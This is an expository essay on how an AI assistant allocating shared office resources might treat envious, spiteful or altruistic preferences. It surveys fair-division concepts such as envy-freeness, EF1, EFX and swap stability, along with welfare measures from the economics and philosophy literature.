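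Russell also worries about what else would be lost if machines ignored such common feelings. Pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others. Many things, such as Olympic medals and some job titles, are *positional goods*, a term he takes from the economist Fred Hirsch for goods valued partly because they put their owner ahead of others. A machine that ignored comparison would count only the medal's value as metal. People can also want to be ahead without being hostile, because, as Tyssedal notes, relative position often determines who gets scarce things such as attractive jobs and urban property.

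The slides are firmer than the book. In the book, Russell is fairly confident about excluding sadism and malice, but he says only that we might propose excluding pride and envy, and then gives reasons for doubt. He hasn't settled the matter since. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he lists the preferences of evil individuals, relative preferences and positional goods among the open research problems. In an undated article for Science Focus, *How to Make AI That Works, for Us*, he only asks whether machines should ignore negatively altruistic preferences.

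Designers could instead limit what the machine may do, without judging why people want it. Russell, replying to an essay by Nathan Gardels, says that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing them (Gardels quotes him in *Human-Compatible AI*). This limits how much weight such a belief can have. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a broader limit based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which, very roughly, people may use AI as they wish as long as they don't use it to harm others.

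Limits of this kind can protect the minority in Williams's example, but they may not help Ben. If he has 10 and X would take away four units, X probably harms him. But if he has 6 and X leaves him there, a ban on harm permits both plans, and Ana's spite can still determine which one is chosen.

### Three reasons for preferring X

Suppose Ana's $e$ is 1.5, so the sum of full utilities is higher under X. She might prefer X out of spite, because she wants Ben to have less. She might find it humiliating to end up behind him, because she has worked in the office longer. Or she might object that his gain is unearned, because he took credit for Cara's work.

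None of these authors discussed Ana, so the table is an inference from their arguments.

| | Spite | Hurt pride | Unearned gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | X | X | X |
| Harsanyi | Y | Y | Y, if her objection counts as resentment |
| Dworkin | Y | Y | Y in the sum; justice is a separate question |
| Goodin | Y | X, unless her pride is perverse | X |
| Ng | Y, unless her distress is extreme | Same | Same |
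| Rawls | Y | Y, unless the gap wounds her self-respect | Correct the injustice |
| Russell | Y | Y, tentatively | No separate rule |

For Ng, "extreme" means that Ana loses more than 1.25 units from distress alone for each unit Ben gets. Above that rate, X has the higher sum.

The last column is the hardest for the filters. Once the assistant has removed Ana's objection, it adds up 7 and 10 and chooses Y, regardless of how Ben got his hours. It therefore needs to consider her complaint separately, and there her motive matters much less. The assistant can check the records to see whether Ben took credit for Cara's work. If he did, that is a reason against Y, even if Ana reports it out of spite and even if nobody minds. The best response may then be a new plan that gives Cara the credit and the better hours. If he didn't, Ana's accusation is false, however strongly she feels.

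This leaves the assistant with fewer motives to judge, but it can't resolve every complaint by looking up a fact. Ana could also describe her hurt pride as a matter of fairness, by arguing that people who have worked in the office longer should get better hours. Ben may think that hours should depend on need. To answer them, the assistant has to decide whether seniority entitles people to better hours, and a rule about hostile preferences doesn't cover that question.

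## What becomes of fair division and envy-freeness?

The assistant can use the theory of fair division to get around disputes like the one over seniority and need. Each person judges the shares by their own standards, so the assistant doesn't have to weigh one person's benefit against another's. A division is *proportional* if each of $n$ people thinks their share is worth at least $1/n$ of the whole. It is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another person's share.

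While in hiding during the Second World War, the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus formulated fair division as a problem about cutting a cake. The cake stands for anything that people can cut at any point and whose parts differ, such as land or time. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018) credits proportionality to Steinhaus, and envy-freeness to Gamow and Stern (1958) and Foley (1967).

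If the assistant hands out everything, and a share is worth the sum of its parts, an envy-free division is also proportional. If Ana thinks that none of three shares is worth more than hers, hers must be worth at least a third of the total to her. For two people the conditions are equivalent, and an ancient method meets both. Ana cuts a cake into two pieces that she values equally, and Ben chooses one.

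*Fairness and externalities* (Velez, 2016) quotes Foley's original test, in which each person imagines changing places with everyone else. The division is equitable if nobody is willing to change. Varian's 1974 version compares only what people consume, so Ana considers whether she would prefer Ben's share to her own. This shortcut relies on the self-sufficiency assumption because it leaves out that Ben would end up with Ana's old share if they changed places.

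### Efficient envy-free divisions

Throwing everything away is envy-free, so we also want the division to be Pareto optimal. For divisible goods, a market in which everyone has the same budget can achieve both.

Suppose the office has 10 hours with a technician and 10 hours in a quiet room. An hour with the technician is worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and an hour in the quiet room is worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben. The assistant gives each of them 10 tokens and charges one token per hour. Ana buys all the technician's hours and Ben buys all the quiet hours. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's share. The division is also efficient. Any set of hours Ana likes as much as her share costs at least 10 tokens, and any she likes better costs more. The same is true of Ben, so a division that helped one without hurting the other would cost more than 20 tokens, but all the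 hours together cost exactly 20.

Economists call this *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. For divisible goods, suitable prices exist under standard conditions, chiefly that preferences are continuous and that people like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes. But if Ana and Ben both want the only parking space, both will try to buy it at any price up to 10 tokens, and neither can afford it above that. Whoever doesn't get the space envies the other.

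Researchers therefore use weaker tests for indivisible items. A division is *envy-free up to one item*, or EF1, if each person's envy of another would disappear if we removed a single item from the other's share. The stricter test, *EFX*, requires the envy to disappear whichever item we remove, even the least valuable. If people care only about their own shares, and extra items never make a share worse, an EF1 division exists. EFX is harder to guarantee. If shares are worth the sum of their items, EFX divisions always exist for three people, but the question is open for four or more. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives a counterexample for other kinds of preferences, and EFX divisions can fail to exist even with diminishing returns.

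### Trading places

Foley's original test still makes sense when people care about one another's shares. Ana compares the actual division with one in which she and Ben have traded shares and everyone else has kept theirs. A division passes the *swap test* if nobody would prefer to trade shares with anyone else in this way.

Suppose the assistant has two items to allocate between Ana and Ben. Item 1 is worth 6 to each of them, and item 2 is worth 5 to Ana and 1 to Ben. If both people are self-regarding, no division is envy-free. When each gets one item, whoever has item 2 would rather have item 1, and when one person gets both, the other would rather have them.

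Now give item 2 to Ana and item 1 to Ben, and let $c$ be Ana's caring coefficient for Ben's benefit. Her utility is $5 + 6c$, and after a trade it would be $6 + c$. She is content if

$$5 + 6c \ge 6 + c, \quad \text{that is, } c \ge 0.2$$

A trade would gain her one unit and lose Ben five, so she won't want it if she gives his utility a weight of at least one fifth. Ben already has the item he prefers, so the division passes.

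Spite can have the opposite effect. Suppose item 2 is worth 7 to Ana, so that the same division gives each of them their favourite and is envy-free in the ordinary sense. If Ana loses $e$ for each unit of Ben's benefit, her utility is $7 - 6e$, compared with $6 - e$ after a trade. Once $e$ exceeds 0.2, she would accept an item she likes less in order to leave Ben with one that is worth only 1 to him. No other division passes the swap test, because Ben objects whenever he doesn't have item 1 and Ana objects if he has both. Requiring the test would therefore let Ana's spite block a division in which each has their favourite. An assistant that already ignores spite can avoid this by applying the test to each person's own benefit instead.

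When values are additive, Ana's comparison with Ben depends only on how much better it is for her to have each item herself than for Ben to have it, as Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, prove. If she cares about his benefit, this difference is

$$w_A(x) - c \, w_B(x)$$

for an item $x$. In the first example with $c = 0.2$, it is 4.8 for both items, which is why she is indifferent to a trade. For two people, the swap test is simply the ordinary test with adjusted values.

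With three people, Ana needs one set of adjusted values to compare her share with Ben's and another to compare it with Cara's. Suppose a printer is worth 6 to everyone, and Ana has coefficients of 0.5 for Ben and −0.5 for Cara. The printer counts as 3 in the comparison with Ben and as 9 in the comparison with Cara. Many standard guarantees depend on each person having a single set of values, so they may not carry over.

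The swap test also misses some of what people care about. Suppose the assistant has one quiet keyboard to give away, and it matters only to Ana, who sits next to Ben and would like him to have it. If Cara gets the keyboard, the division passes the test. Ana gains nothing by trading with Cara, since Ana's own typing doesn't bother her, or with Ben, who also has nothing. She wants Ben and Cara to trade. A stronger condition, *swap stability*, requires that nobody would prefer a trade between any two people, including two others. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure.

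### Cutting a cake when people care who gets it

*Externalities in Cake Cutting*, by Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang, introduced swap stability in a model where each person may benefit from pieces that go to others. It also adapted proportionality to require that each person get at least $1/n$ of the utility they would have under their best division, which may give most of the cake to somebody else.

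When people care about each other's shares, some of the usual implications between the conditions no longer hold. Even for two people, a proportional division can fail the swap test. For three or more, a division can pass the swap test without being proportional, as the keyboard example shows. But if a division of the whole cake is swap stable, it is also proportional. To prove this, we add up the swap-stability conditions for all pairs of people, which shows that Ana's utility is at least $1/n$ of the sum of what the whole cake would be worth to her if it went to her, to Ben, to Cara and so on. When nobody's share harms her, even her ideal division can't be worth more than that sum.

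The last step fails if people are spiteful. Suppose an hour in the meeting room is worth 1 to whoever uses it, with every minute worth the same, and Ana and Ben each have a coefficient of −0.5 for the other's benefit. However the assistant divides the hour, their utilities sum to 0.5. Each would have a utility of 1 with the whole hour, so they can't both get half of that, 0.5.

The *average share*, a benchmark proposed in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* (2018), avoids this problem. It is the utility a person would expect if a lottery decided who got each item. In the meeting room example, Ana's average share is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.25$, which is also what she gets if they split the hour equally. The summing argument shows that any swap-stable division gives everyone at least their average share, even when people are spiteful, because the argument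 required the absence of harm only for the comparison with a person's ideal division.

Swap-stable divisions exist when each person's values vary continuously along the cake. Brânzei and colleagues prove this with a theorem by Noga Alon, which implies that the assistant can cut the cake into $n$ shares that are equal by every relevant standard at once. For three people, there are up to nine standards, such as what each share would be worth to Ana if Ben had it. If the shares are equal by all nine, swapping them makes no difference to anyone. This takes at most $(n-1)n^2$ cuts, or 18 for three people, whereas two cuts are enough for an envy-free division among three self-regarding people. Brânzei and colleagues leave harmful externalities for future work, but an equal split of the harms would make swaps irrelevant in the same way.

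Finding a suitable division is harder than proving that one exists. The usual cake-cutting procedures ask people how much they value a piece, or where they would cut to get a piece of a given value. When two people care only about their own pieces, one such question to Ana is enough for her to cut the cake into two pieces she values equally. Brânzei and colleagues let the procedure ask the same questions about pieces that go to others, and prove that no finite procedure can then guarantee a proportional division of the whole cake, even for two people.

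In the proof, the cake is worth $2/3$ to each person if they get all of it and $1/3$ if the other does. Ana's and Ben's conditions can then both hold only if Ana's piece is worth exactly $1/6$ more to her when she gets it than when Ben does. Each question reveals only one of those two values, and after any number of cuts the other may still differ slightly from what the conditions require. The procedure can guarantee each person $1/n^2$ of their best possible utility by treating each person as if they cared only about the recipient who matters most to them.

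The difficulty disappears if the procedure may ask Ana for her ideal division of a stretch of cake and its value to her. Every standard proportional procedure then works again. An assistant would therefore do better to ask Ana how she would divide the afternoon between herself and Ben than to ask separately about her time and his. (This assumes honest answers. Li, Zhang and Zhang, in *Truthful Cake Cutting Mechanisms with Externalities*, show that under some natural assumptions no truthful cake-cutting mechanism exists when people's concern is a percentage of the values that others report.)

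### Using money to compensate people

When items are indivisible, money can make up for an unattractive one. In Velez's model, $n$ people each receive one object and part of a fixed budget, as when employees get tasks and pay. Velez calls divisions that pass the swap test *noncontestable* and proves that they exist if preferences are continuous, the concern for others is anonymous, and all but one person can be compensated.

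A person can be compensated, in this sense, if whenever she gets no money, she is willing to trade with at least one person who gets some. The requirement can fail because the budget is too small or because she cares too much about what the others have. One person may be exempt because the assistant can give that person the object that no money would make up for missing out on.

Concern is *anonymous* if it makes no difference to Ana which of the other people has which share. Velez gives an example in which it isn't anonymous. Ana, Ben and Cara each get a desk and some money. Cara cares only about her money. Ben would pay 1 to have the window desk. Ana doesn't care which desk she has, but loses 2 if Ben has the window desk.

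Cara must get at least as much money as anyone else, or she would trade. Ana must get at least as much as Cara, because trading with Cara has no effect on Ben's desk. So Ana and Cara get equal amounts, and Ben gets no more than they do. Ben must then have the window desk, or he would trade with whoever has it and be better off by at least 1. He must also get at most 1 less than Ana, or he would trade with her. But then Ana would trade with him, since she would lose at most 1 in money and avoid her loss of 2. So no division is envy-free, whatever the budget.

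Even with anonymous concern, a noncontestable division can be inefficient. Suppose Ana dislikes being ahead of Ben so much that she loses more than half a unit of utility for every euro of the gap. If she gives him one euro, the gap shrinks by two, so they both gain. For people who dislike inequality and value each extra euro equally, Velez proves that noncontestable divisions exist when the budget is large enough. However strongly people mind being behind, these divisions are always efficient if the coefficient for being ahead is below $(n-1)/n$, which is one half for two people and 0.9 for ten.

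He has a similar result for people who benefit from a fixed fraction of other people's money, for instance by using equipment that a colleague buys. If every fraction is below $1/(n-1)$ and the budget is large enough, noncontestable divisions exist, and all of them are efficient. In an office of eleven people the limit is 0.1, and above it a euro given to Ana could benefit her colleagues more in total than it benefits her.

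### Indivisible items without money

For settings without money, Aziz and colleagues adapted EF1 and EFX to the swap test. They had to redefine which items the test may remove, because removing an item can increase envy. If an item is worth 5 to Ana when she has it and 10 to her when Ben has it, she has a reason not to swap with Ben while he holds it, so removing it would increase her envy. Under their version of EFX, any single removal that reduces Ana's envy must eliminate it.

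For two people, EFX divisions still exist. The assistant can divide the items so that Ana would be satisfied with either share, up to one item, and then let Ben choose. For three people, an EFX division may not exist, even though one always exists for three self-regarding people with additive values. The counterexample has six ordinary items and one special item. The table gives each person's adjusted values, which measure how much more that person values having an item than the other person having it.

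| Comparison | Each ordinary item | Special item |
|---|---|---|
| Ana with Ben or Cara | 5 | 1 |
| Ben with Ana, or Cara with Ana | 5 | 8 |
| Ben with Cara, or Cara with Ben | 5 | 24 |

Ben and Cara each find it much worse for the other to have the special item than for Ana to have it. Suppose Ana gets it. If she has at most one ordinary item, Ben or Cara has at least three, and she compares at most 6 with at least 10 even after we remove an ordinary item from that person's share. If she has two or more, Ben or Cara has at most two, and that person compares at most 10 with at least 13 after we remove an ordinary item from Ana's share.

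Now suppose Ben gets the special item. If he gets nothing else, Ana and Cara must have three ordinary items each to avoid lasting envy between them, and Ben compares his 8 with 10 after a removal. If he also gets an ordinary item, Cara still compares her share with at least 24 after we remove it. She would need five ordinary items to match that, which would leave Ana with none. The same reasoning applies if Cara gets the special item, so every division fails.

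EF1 is easier to satisfy. If Ben gets the special item and everybody gets two ordinary ones, removing the special item ends all envy. Aziz and colleagues proved that an EF1 division always exists for two people. They also proved it for three people if every value is 0 or 1 and nobody would rather see another person get an item than have it themselves. They reduced the three-person problem to cases with at most 12 items and checked those by computer.

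Connor and colleagues settled the general question in January 2026 by showing that EF1 divisions don't always exist, even when every value is 0 or 1. The number of items the assistant may have to ignore grows with the square root of the number of people, and a fast algorithm finds a division that matches this bound up to a constant factor.

An EF1 allocation may not exist even if only one person's share matters to others. Suppose each of Ana's colleagues resents her having some of the items, and is as happy for her to have the rest as to have them himself. The construction pairs colleagues so that each resents her having exactly the items the other doesn't. To keep both content, Ana's share must contain about $1/n$ of the items on each colleague's list of resented items. With enough overlapping lists, no share can come close to this proportion on all of them at once.

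The proof tells us little about an office, though. Its lower bound on the number of ignored items is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(n-1)/2 - 1}}{96}$$

which exceeds 1 only for groups of more than 18,000 people. Smaller counterexamples may exist, and the authors list finding one as an open problem. For now, no one knows whether four colleagues who care about one another can always have an EF1 division.

The standard guarantees return if Ana's adjusted value for each item is the same whichever colleague she compares herself with. This happens if an item given to someone else affects her equally no matter who gets it, a condition that resembles Velez's anonymity condition. Without such structure, even deciding whether an EFX division exists can be slow. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities*, prove that this problem is NP-complete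 for three people, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. The problem becomes manageable when both the number of people and the number of different values are small.

Aziz and colleagues also propose a guarantee that holds for any number of people and any mixture of kindness and spite. Each person's *general fair share* is the utility of their worst possible outcome plus $1/n$ of the difference between their best and worst. Everyone can reach this share up to one item, meaning that each person would have at least that much if the assistant could reassign one item in their favour. To find such a division, people take turns deciding who gets one of the remaining items. On each turn, the person picks the item for which the difference in their own utility between the best and worst recipient is largest. This procedure would solve the keyboard problem if Ana went first, because she could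 give the keyboard to Ben.

It would also let Ana use her turn against Ben. In the second example with two items, if Ana goes first and cares only about her own benefit, she takes item 2, which is worth 7 to her, and leaves Ben item 1, which is worth 6 to him. If her $e$ is 0.5, item 1 makes a difference of $6 + 3 = 9$ to her and item 2 only $7 + 0.5 = 7.5$, so she takes item 1 and leaves Ben with a benefit of 1. The guarantee still holds because it allows for reassigning one item, which is a large correction when there are only two.

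### Does an envy-free division prevent envy?

Velez chose the word "noncontestable" partly because "envy-free" could mislead readers into thinking that such divisions minimise a painful feeling. An envy-free division can easily leave someone feeling envious. Suppose Ana's hours are worth 7 to her and Ben's are worth 10 to him, while Ben's hours would be worth only 6 to Ana and hers only 4 to Ben. The division is envy-free because neither values the other's hours more than their own. But if Ana minds that Ben is happier with his hours than she is with hers, and her utility falls by 0.3 for every unit by which he is ahead, her envy lowers it by 0.9. The division still passes the swap test when this loss is counted, since $7 - 0.9 = 6.1$ is more than the 6 she would have after a trade.

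Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, tested which comparison matters more to people. The 204 participants, recruited at the University of Bonn, bargained in pairs or groups of three over items worth different amounts of money to each of them. They could exchange messages, usually saw one another's payoffs, and earned nothing in a round if they failed to agree.

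In some rounds, pairs could choose an efficient division that gave them almost equal payoffs, such as 46 and 47, but left one person preferring the other's items. Or they could choose an efficient, envy-free division with a larger gap, such as 55 and 38. Of the 70 pairs that reached an agreement, 62 chose the nearly equal payoffs and only 4 the envy-free division. In other rounds, the nearly equal division was also envy-free, and 66 of 70 pairs chose it. The difference is small, but the authors report that the effect of envy-freeness was statistically significant ($p = 0.04$). They conclude that envy-freeness matters mainly when other fairness criteria don't settle the choice.

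This suggests that an assistant can pass the envy-free test and still leave people unhappy about the gap between them. But the experiment measured what people agreed to rather than how they felt, and it made the gap unusually easy to see, since Ana normally sees Ben's hours but not a number for how much he enjoys them.

Kyropoulou and colleagues had 131 people divide cakes with computer players. Each participant saw how much they would value the other shares, and the computer players had no feelings to compare with their own. More than 80 percent thought the procedures designed to be envy-free were fair, compared with less than half for procedures that were only proportional. Participants often misreported their preferences, so even under the envy-free procedures they preferred another share in 7 to 28 percent of cases, compared with more than half under the others. People seem to care whether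 they prefer someone else's share when that is the only comparison they can make.

How much people can see of a division may therefore matter as much as the division itself. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) compares EF1 with an alternative that hides who received some of the items. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), participants were generally more satisfied with approaches that withhold information than with those, like EF1, that hypothetically remove an item. An assistant could probably also reduce envy by hiding some of the shares, but then colleagues couldn't check whether the division was fair.

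## Which welfare measures allow for concern about others?

A fairness test can only pass or fail a division, so if two plans both pass, or both fail, the assistant needs a measure of welfare to rank them. Mori gives the example of a wealthy person who supports a more progressive tax because she cares about fairness. She will have less to spend, but she prefers the world with the tax, so it isn't obvious whether the measure should record her as better or worse off. According to Mori, economists have studied this question far less than the role of such preferences in games and markets.

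### Sums, products and the lowest utility

With an $e$ of 0.5, Y has the higher sum and product of full utilities, but X has the higher minimum. Ana's and Ben's utilities are 3 and 6 under X, with a product of 18, and 2 and 10 under Y, with a product of 20. When applied to own benefits, all three rules rank Y higher.

The three rules switch to X at different levels of envy:

| Rule applied to full utilities | X ranks higher when $e$ exceeds |
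|---|---|
| Lowest utility | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.53 |
| Sum | 1.25 |

The first threshold is also the point at which Ana starts to prefer X. As long as she has the lowest utility, the rule chooses the option she prefers, no matter how little she would lose or how much Ben would gain from the alternative. Suppose a plan raised Ben's benefit from 6 to 1,000 and left Ana's at 6. Even if $e$ were only 0.001, her utility would fall from 5.994 to 5, and the rule would reject the plan.

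Envy can also make her the worst-off person. If she has a benefit of 8 and Ben has 6, an $e$ of 0.5 lowers her utility to 5, so the rule gives her priority even though her benefit is larger than his.

This makes the sum and the product look safer, but they do worse when the assistant has a fixed amount to divide. Suppose it has 10 units of benefit for Ana and Ben, and Ben cares only about himself. Ana's share under each rule depends on her caring coefficient for his benefit:

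| Rule | Ana is kind (+0.5) | Ana is self-regarding | Ana is envious (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | any share | 10 |
| Product | 0 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Lowest utility | 3.33 | 5 | 6 |

All three rules reward envy and penalise kindness. When one person's gain is another's loss, the lowest-utility rule does so least, although it is also the most exposed to a veto.

### Measuring welfare in equal shares

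These rules treat Ana's 3 and Ben's 6 as measurements on the same scale, which is part of the problem. Ana and Ben each have 6 units of benefit. Even if a unit means the same for both, it's odd to conclude from her envy that she is only half as well off as he is.

The assistant could ask each person a different question: which equal distribution would be exactly as good, in your view, as the one we have? The answer $q_i$ solves

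$$U_i(q_i, q_i) = U_i(w_A, w_B)$$

and the assistant then ranks plans by the lowest $q_i$. Under X both answers are 6. Under Y, Ana's utility is 2, and an equal distribution of $q$ gives her $q - 0.5q$, so her answer is 4. Ben's is 10.

In the division of 10 units, this measure recommends 5 each whether Ana is kind, self-regarding or envious, so she no longer gains by being envious or loses by being kind. At 5 each, both answers are 5. Under any other division, whoever gets less than half prefers the equal split if their caring coefficient is between −1 and 1, so the lowest answer is below 5.

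The aim of making people equally well off, rather than giving them equal resources, is usually called welfare egalitarianism. Treibich (2019), one of the papers Mori lists, studies it for people with preferences about others, including altruists. (The formula above is only a simple example of such a measure.)

The measure still ranks X above Y, because the lowest answer is 6 under X and 4 under Y. Ana can't use her envy to claim a larger share of a fixed amount, but she can use it to stop Ben from gaining. The measure also fails when $e$ is 1 or more, because larger equal distributions then give Ana no additional utility and the question has no sensible answer.

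### Leaving envy out without overruling anyone

If people's envy is mild enough, the assistant can leave it out of its welfare measure and still never go against a unanimous wish. Decerf and Van der Linden (2016) showed this for people who may envy one another but don't care for one another.

With two people it takes only a few lines to see why. Suppose a change alters Ana's benefit by $\Delta w_A$ and Ben's by $\Delta w_B$, and neither of them objects. Then

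$$\Delta w_A \ge e_A\,\Delta w_B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta w_B \ge e_B\,\Delta w_A$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ measure how much each minds the other's benefit. Combining the two gives $\Delta w_A \ge e_A e_B\,\Delta w_A$. If $e_A e_B$ is less than 1, this can't be true when $\Delta w_A$ is negative, so Ana doesn't lose any benefit of her own, and by the same reasoning neither does Ben. Whatever they both accept therefore leaves each with at least as much as before. A rule that respects unanimity about own benefits will respect unanimity about full preferences too, without knowing anything about envy.

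The general condition is that people never all agree to throw resources away. In larger groups, it holds if each person's envy coefficients for everyone else sum to less than 1. The office of eleven violates the condition if each person's ten coefficients are 0.15 (a sum of 1.5), but not if they are 0.09 (a sum of 0.9).

The measure combines the Pareto principle with a modest requirement of equality. If one person has more of every good than an equal share and another has less of every good, a transfer from the first to the second must not make things worse, provided that the first stays above the equal share and the second below it. For each person, the assistant finds the fraction or multiple $\lambda$ of an equal share that is as good for that person as what they have. It ranks divisions by their lowest $\lambda$ and breaks ties by the next lowest.

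In the earlier example, the office has 10 technician hours and 10 quiet hours. An equal share is 5 of each, which is worth 15 to Ana and 15 to Ben. If Ana has all the technician hours and Ben has all the quiet hours, each has a share worth 20 and a $\lambda$ of 1.33. The measure ranks this above the equal split, where both have a $\lambda$ of 1. In the choice between X and Y, where benefit is the only good, it ranks Y higher because the lowest benefit is 7 under Y and 6 under X.

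This is convenient for an assistant because it only needs to know how each person ranks their own bundles, information that standard procedures already require. Ana's ranking also doesn't have to be separable from Ben's share in Mori's strict sense. She may value an extra hour more when she has fewer hours than Ben, as long as Ben's hours never change which bundle she likes best for herself.

Strong envy brings back the conflict between equality and unanimity. Suppose an equal share is 6, Ana and Ben have 2 each, and Cara and Dan have 10 each. The assistant could take one unit from Cara for Ana and one from Dan for Ben, which would bring everyone closer to an equal share. But if Ana and Ben each count a unit gained by the other as a loss of two units, the plan leaves both of them worse off by one unit. Cara and Dan each give up a unit, so all four people oppose the transfers.

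Even mild envy of particular goods can bring the measure into conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose Ana minds Ben having the technician's hours, however little he enjoys them, and Ben is indifferent between keeping two of those hours and exchanging them for one quiet hour that nobody is using. Ana would welcome the exchange, so the Pareto principle favours it. But Ben's $\lambda$ doesn't change, so the measure ranks the two outcomes equally. No other rule based on the same two principles works for all preferences of this kind, because some of them produce a cycle.

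The guarantee can also fail when people are kind. Ben's four friends each wanted to give up 2.9 units so that he could have 10, but after the transfer they might have the lowest $\lambda$ in the office. The measure would then reject a plan that all five wanted.

The conclusion also depends on what the assistant wants to equalise. If it wants people to have equal resources, it can ignore their feelings about one another. If it wants them to be equally satisfied with the whole distribution, Decerf and Van der Linden show that it can't ignore those feelings, at least if it also respects unanimity. For this second aim they offer another measure, in which Ana's $\lambda$ is now the number that makes her indifferent between the actual distribution and one where she gets $\lambda$ times an equal share and everybody else gets $1/\lambda$ times an equal share. An envious person would prefer a higher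 $\lambda$ both because she gets more and because everybody else gets less.

In the running example, the ranking of X and Y depends on the size of the reference share. If it is 6, everyone has a $\lambda$ of 1 under X, while Ana's falls to 0.89 under Y, so X ranks higher. If it is 8.5, half of the 17 units that Y provides, the lowest $\lambda$ is Ben's 0.71 under X and Ana's 0.83 under Y, so Y ranks higher. The assistant would have to decide how much there is to share before it could tell whether Ana's envy should prevail, and there may be no neutral way to decide this when plans differ in their total benefit.

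### Caring about those outside the group

Filters that remove all preferences about others left the assistant with no basis for dividing a charity budget, but keeping those preferences in the measure creates a different problem. In *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare*, Fleurbaey and Van der Linden (2021) consider people who each have a private income and also care about the welfare of other species. They show that no ranking can both be egalitarian among humans and always respect what humans unanimously prefer.

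The two aims can conflict. Suppose one unit of animal welfare is worth 4 units of income to Ana and 1 to Ben.

| Ana's income | Ben's income | Animal welfare | Compared with the line above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | Both are indifferent |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 1 | Better, because incomes are more equal |
| 10.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Both are indifferent |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | Better, because incomes are more equal |

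The last line is the same as the first, so the distribution would have to be better than itself. Ana is richer than Ben when they keep the money and poorer when they spend it on animals, so "help the poorer person" means helping Ben in the first case and Ana in the second.

Fleurbaey and Van der Linden propose respecting unanimous preferences only when doing so doesn't reduce the welfare of other species. This removes the fourth line, which moves resources away from the animals, so the cycle disappears. It also gives the animals some protection even if no human cares about them, whereas before they counted only if a human did.

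However, egalitarianism and unanimity together then imply a form of dictatorship by the humans who care most about other species. This is easiest to see with an extreme egalitarian, who always gives priority to whoever has the lowest income. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 8 each. Both would agree to a unit of animal welfare if Ana paid 3.9 and Ben 0.9, which leaves them with 4.1 and 7.1. The egalitarian would then approve of taking 2.9 from Ben even if only 0.1 of it reached Ana. Each now has 4.2, so Ben has given up 3.8 for something he values at 1. Ben agreed to the first step, but the two steps together let Ana's preferences decide the outcome.

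This may be acceptable if one thinks Ben is neglecting the claims of animals. It seems harder to defend when the outside cause is Ana's favourite museum, yet the mathematics is the same in both cases.

### Letting members correct one another

None of these measures takes into account whether a preference is bad. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, note that people may refuse to compromise with preferences they consider wrong, for instance because those preferences harm others or are morally unacceptable. They may still be willing to compromise with someone who thinks that society should accept such preferences. So each member has a view of how to correct everybody's preferences, and the group combines these views instead of applying one official filter.

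Society can combine the members' corrected preferences in two ways. Each member can first combine all the corrected preferences into one ranking, and society then combines the rankings. Or society can first use everyone's views to settle on one corrected preference for each member, and then combine those.

The order in which an assistant averages people's views and combines utilities can change which plan it chooses. Suppose a plan gives Ana and Ben a utility of 8 each by their own accounts, but each thinks the other's enjoyment rests on bad motives and would count it as 2. Under a second plan, they agree that each gets 4. The assistant averages different views of the same person's utility and judges plans by the lowest utility. If it first takes the lowest utility in each person's view, it gets 2 from both views of the first plan, so it chooses the second. If it first averages the two views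 of each person's utility, Ana and Ben each get 5 under the first plan, so it chooses the first.

If the plans are scored by the sum of utilities instead of the lowest utility, the first scores 10 under both methods and the second scores 8. Segal and Zhou prove that if the two methods always produce the same ranking, the group must be adding up functions of the corrected utilities. This is less restrictive than adding the utilities themselves. For example, the group could add square roots, which gives some priority to the worse-off, or logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying positive utilities.

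The members' own views determine how much envy counts. If each person in the office of eleven considers their own resentment justified and everyone else's wrong, averaging those views leaves only one eleventh of each person's resentment. A plan that gives everyone 8 then counts as about 6.9 per person and a plan that gives everyone 6 as about 5.2, so the group chooses the first although all eleven prefer the second. Many people would welcome that result. But a group whose members all regard a minority's wishes as misguided could use the same procedure to remove those wishes. The assistant would also need to collect every member's opinion of every other member's motives.

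### When the complication makes no difference

Sometimes an analysis that includes concern for others leads to the same conclusions as one that leaves it out. Mori cites Winter (1969), Dufwenberg et al. (2011) and Eden (2024) for conditions under which this happens.

Dufwenberg and co-authors study markets, where the condition to check is separability, meaning that what other people buy does not affect how Ana ranks the baskets she could buy for herself. If this holds and she takes prices and other people's purchases as given, she buys the same basket whether she loves or hates her neighbours. If this is true of everyone, prices and trades are the same as they would be among self-regarding people. Separability fails for fashions and status goods, because their value to Ana depends on what others have.

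Even if people who care about others make the same trades as selfish people, the outcome may not be equally good. Suppose Ana and Cara each have a caring coefficient of 0.6 for Ben's benefit and none for each other's. Neither will give him a unit on her own, since it costs her 1 and is worth 0.6 to her. If both gave one, Ben would gain 2, which is worth 1.2 to each of them, and all three would be better off. The market outcome, in which neither gives, is efficient when measured by own benefits alone but not when the measure includes their concern for Ben.

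Winter's paper concerns the second theorem of welfare economics. Under the theorem's standard conditions, a market can reach any efficient allocation if someone first redistributes the initial resources suitably. This still holds when people are kind, provided that they want for others what those others want for themselves. If a change would benefit someone without making anyone else worse off, kind people would all welcome it. So every allocation that is efficient by their full preferences is also efficient when only each person's own benefit is counted, and with separable preferences a market can reach it. To find the right redistribution, though, the assistant would have to know how much people care about each other.

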